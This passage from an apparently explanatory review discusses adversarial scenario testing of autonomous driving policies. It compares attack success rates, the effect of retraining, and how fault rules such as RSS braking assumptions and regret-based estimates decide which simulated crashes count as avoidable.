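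This limit did not make the attacks less successful. They caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the best rival method, ChatScene. In a test with vehicles running red lights, attackers caused collisions in 75% of runs when trained with only the physical limit, 37% when trained with only an estimate of the car's risk, and 93% when trained with both.

Retraining gives better evidence that the failures were avoidable. After a tested car was trained against these attacks, its collision rate on new routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. It improved this much with only four inputs: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, how fast it was turning and whether a vehicle was in front. However, the original failures may not be representative of cars with more information. When Ruan and colleagues tried a set of left-turn attacks on four other driving programs, three crashed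 only 11–16% of the time.

Excluding unavoidable crashes does not always change a result much. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests how driving programs react to an obstacle inserted in their path. It marks a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared could not prevent it. Collisions were unavoidable in 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another when the obstacle was half a second ahead, and in none at longer times. Leaving these cases out changed the measured effect by at most 0.2 percentage points.

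### The judgements inside a fault rule

The assumed braking rate alone can determine who is blamed for a crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop at the braking rate of 4 metres per second squared used by Yang and colleagues, but only 25 metres at the 8 used in ReactBench-AD. A crash into an obstacle that appears 40 metres ahead is therefore unavoidable at the first rate but avoidable at the second. Corso and colleagues warn that such parameters affect which failures the search finds and say companies should choose them carefully.

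A rule that considers only the last moments can also favour fast driving. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled time in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space beside it or enough room ahead to stop. They chose these thresholds themselves and describe the result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

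By this rule, 39.8% of the collisions at 60 miles per hour were avoidable. When the same driving program went 20% slower, 80.3% were avoidable, although the program crashed in about 90% of runs at both speeds. The researchers' formula gives a stopping distance of about 57 metres at the higher speed and 37 at the lower. A fast car may therefore seem less at fault because its speed has already made the crash unavoidable. The share of avoidable collisions also depends on the driving program, since it was 84.1% when a different program drove at the higher speed limit.

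Fault rules also reflect views about who deserves protection. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a car that is standing still is never at fault, but contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, always counts against the car. These rules conflict when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car, so a programmer has to decide which takes priority. Under RSS, if a parked vehicle or a building hides one driver from another, they may collide without either clearly being responsible.

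A driver who is not at fault may still be expected to avoid a crash. Mobileye's RSS includes a rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye explains that the car should swerve into the next lane to miss a sudden obstacle, even if this breaks the rules about lane markings. If another car runs a red light and the tested car has time to brake but does not, a filter that discards every crash someone else started would hide this serious weakness.

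### Fault compared with regret

Filtering by regret would keep the red-light crash, whoever broke the rules, because the car would have done better by braking. But regret also compares the car's policy with policies that would have avoided a crash by luck. Suppose a pedestrian follows a fixed path that happens to end at the stopped car's bumper. Stopping 2 metres earlier would have avoided the collision, so regret is high, although the driver had no reason to stop there. If the pedestrian instead pursues the car wherever it stops, regret may be close to zero. A fault rule more sensibly clears the stopped car in both cases.

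Fault can also mislead in the opposite way, by counting crashes the victim could not have avoided. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second, and the car brakes too gently. The car has driven improperly, so Corso and colleagues' term may count the crash. But even if the car had braked immediately at the required rate, it would have needed 9 metres to stop. Their term measures how much improper driving came before the crash, but doesn't check whether proper driving would have prevented it.

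Regret also depends on what the alternative driver knows. *From Attacks to Curricula* calls a scenario solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely. It tests this with an expert driver that knows where the other vehicles will go and must complete at least 85% of the route without a collision. Training the attacker to prefer solvable scenarios reduced unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after.

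However, some of the solvable scenarios may require foresight that no real driver has. The expert also follows fixed rules, so it may fail where a better driver would succeed. The totals match 32 candidate paths for each of 480 traffic scenes, so they probably include paths that never caused a crash. If so, these percentages are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, which cover only collisions.

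Running an expert through every scenario also takes computation. *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* (2024) avoids this by estimating regret from the tested car's own history:

$$\text{Regret} \approx \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H} \big( R_{\max} - V(s_t) \big).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return achieved so far in the scenario, $V(s_t)$ is the return the current policy can expect from the state at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the episode. This estimate takes little compute, but it can miss the worst weaknesses. If the car has crashed every time, its best return is also poor, so the estimate is close to zero even if another driver could easily have avoided the crash.

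Xiao and colleagues' reference drivers are a compromise between fault and regret. Replaying the crash shows whether different driving would have prevented it, as regret requires, and using a careful driver excludes escapes that depend on luck or knowledge of the future. Ordinary players have a similar role in Tseng and colleagues' standard for Go programs. The result is still a yes or no, although some crashes are much harder to avoid than others. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) points to grading them by how narrow the escape path was and how quickly the driver had to react. A tester could then prioritize crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided easily and keep the harder ones on record.
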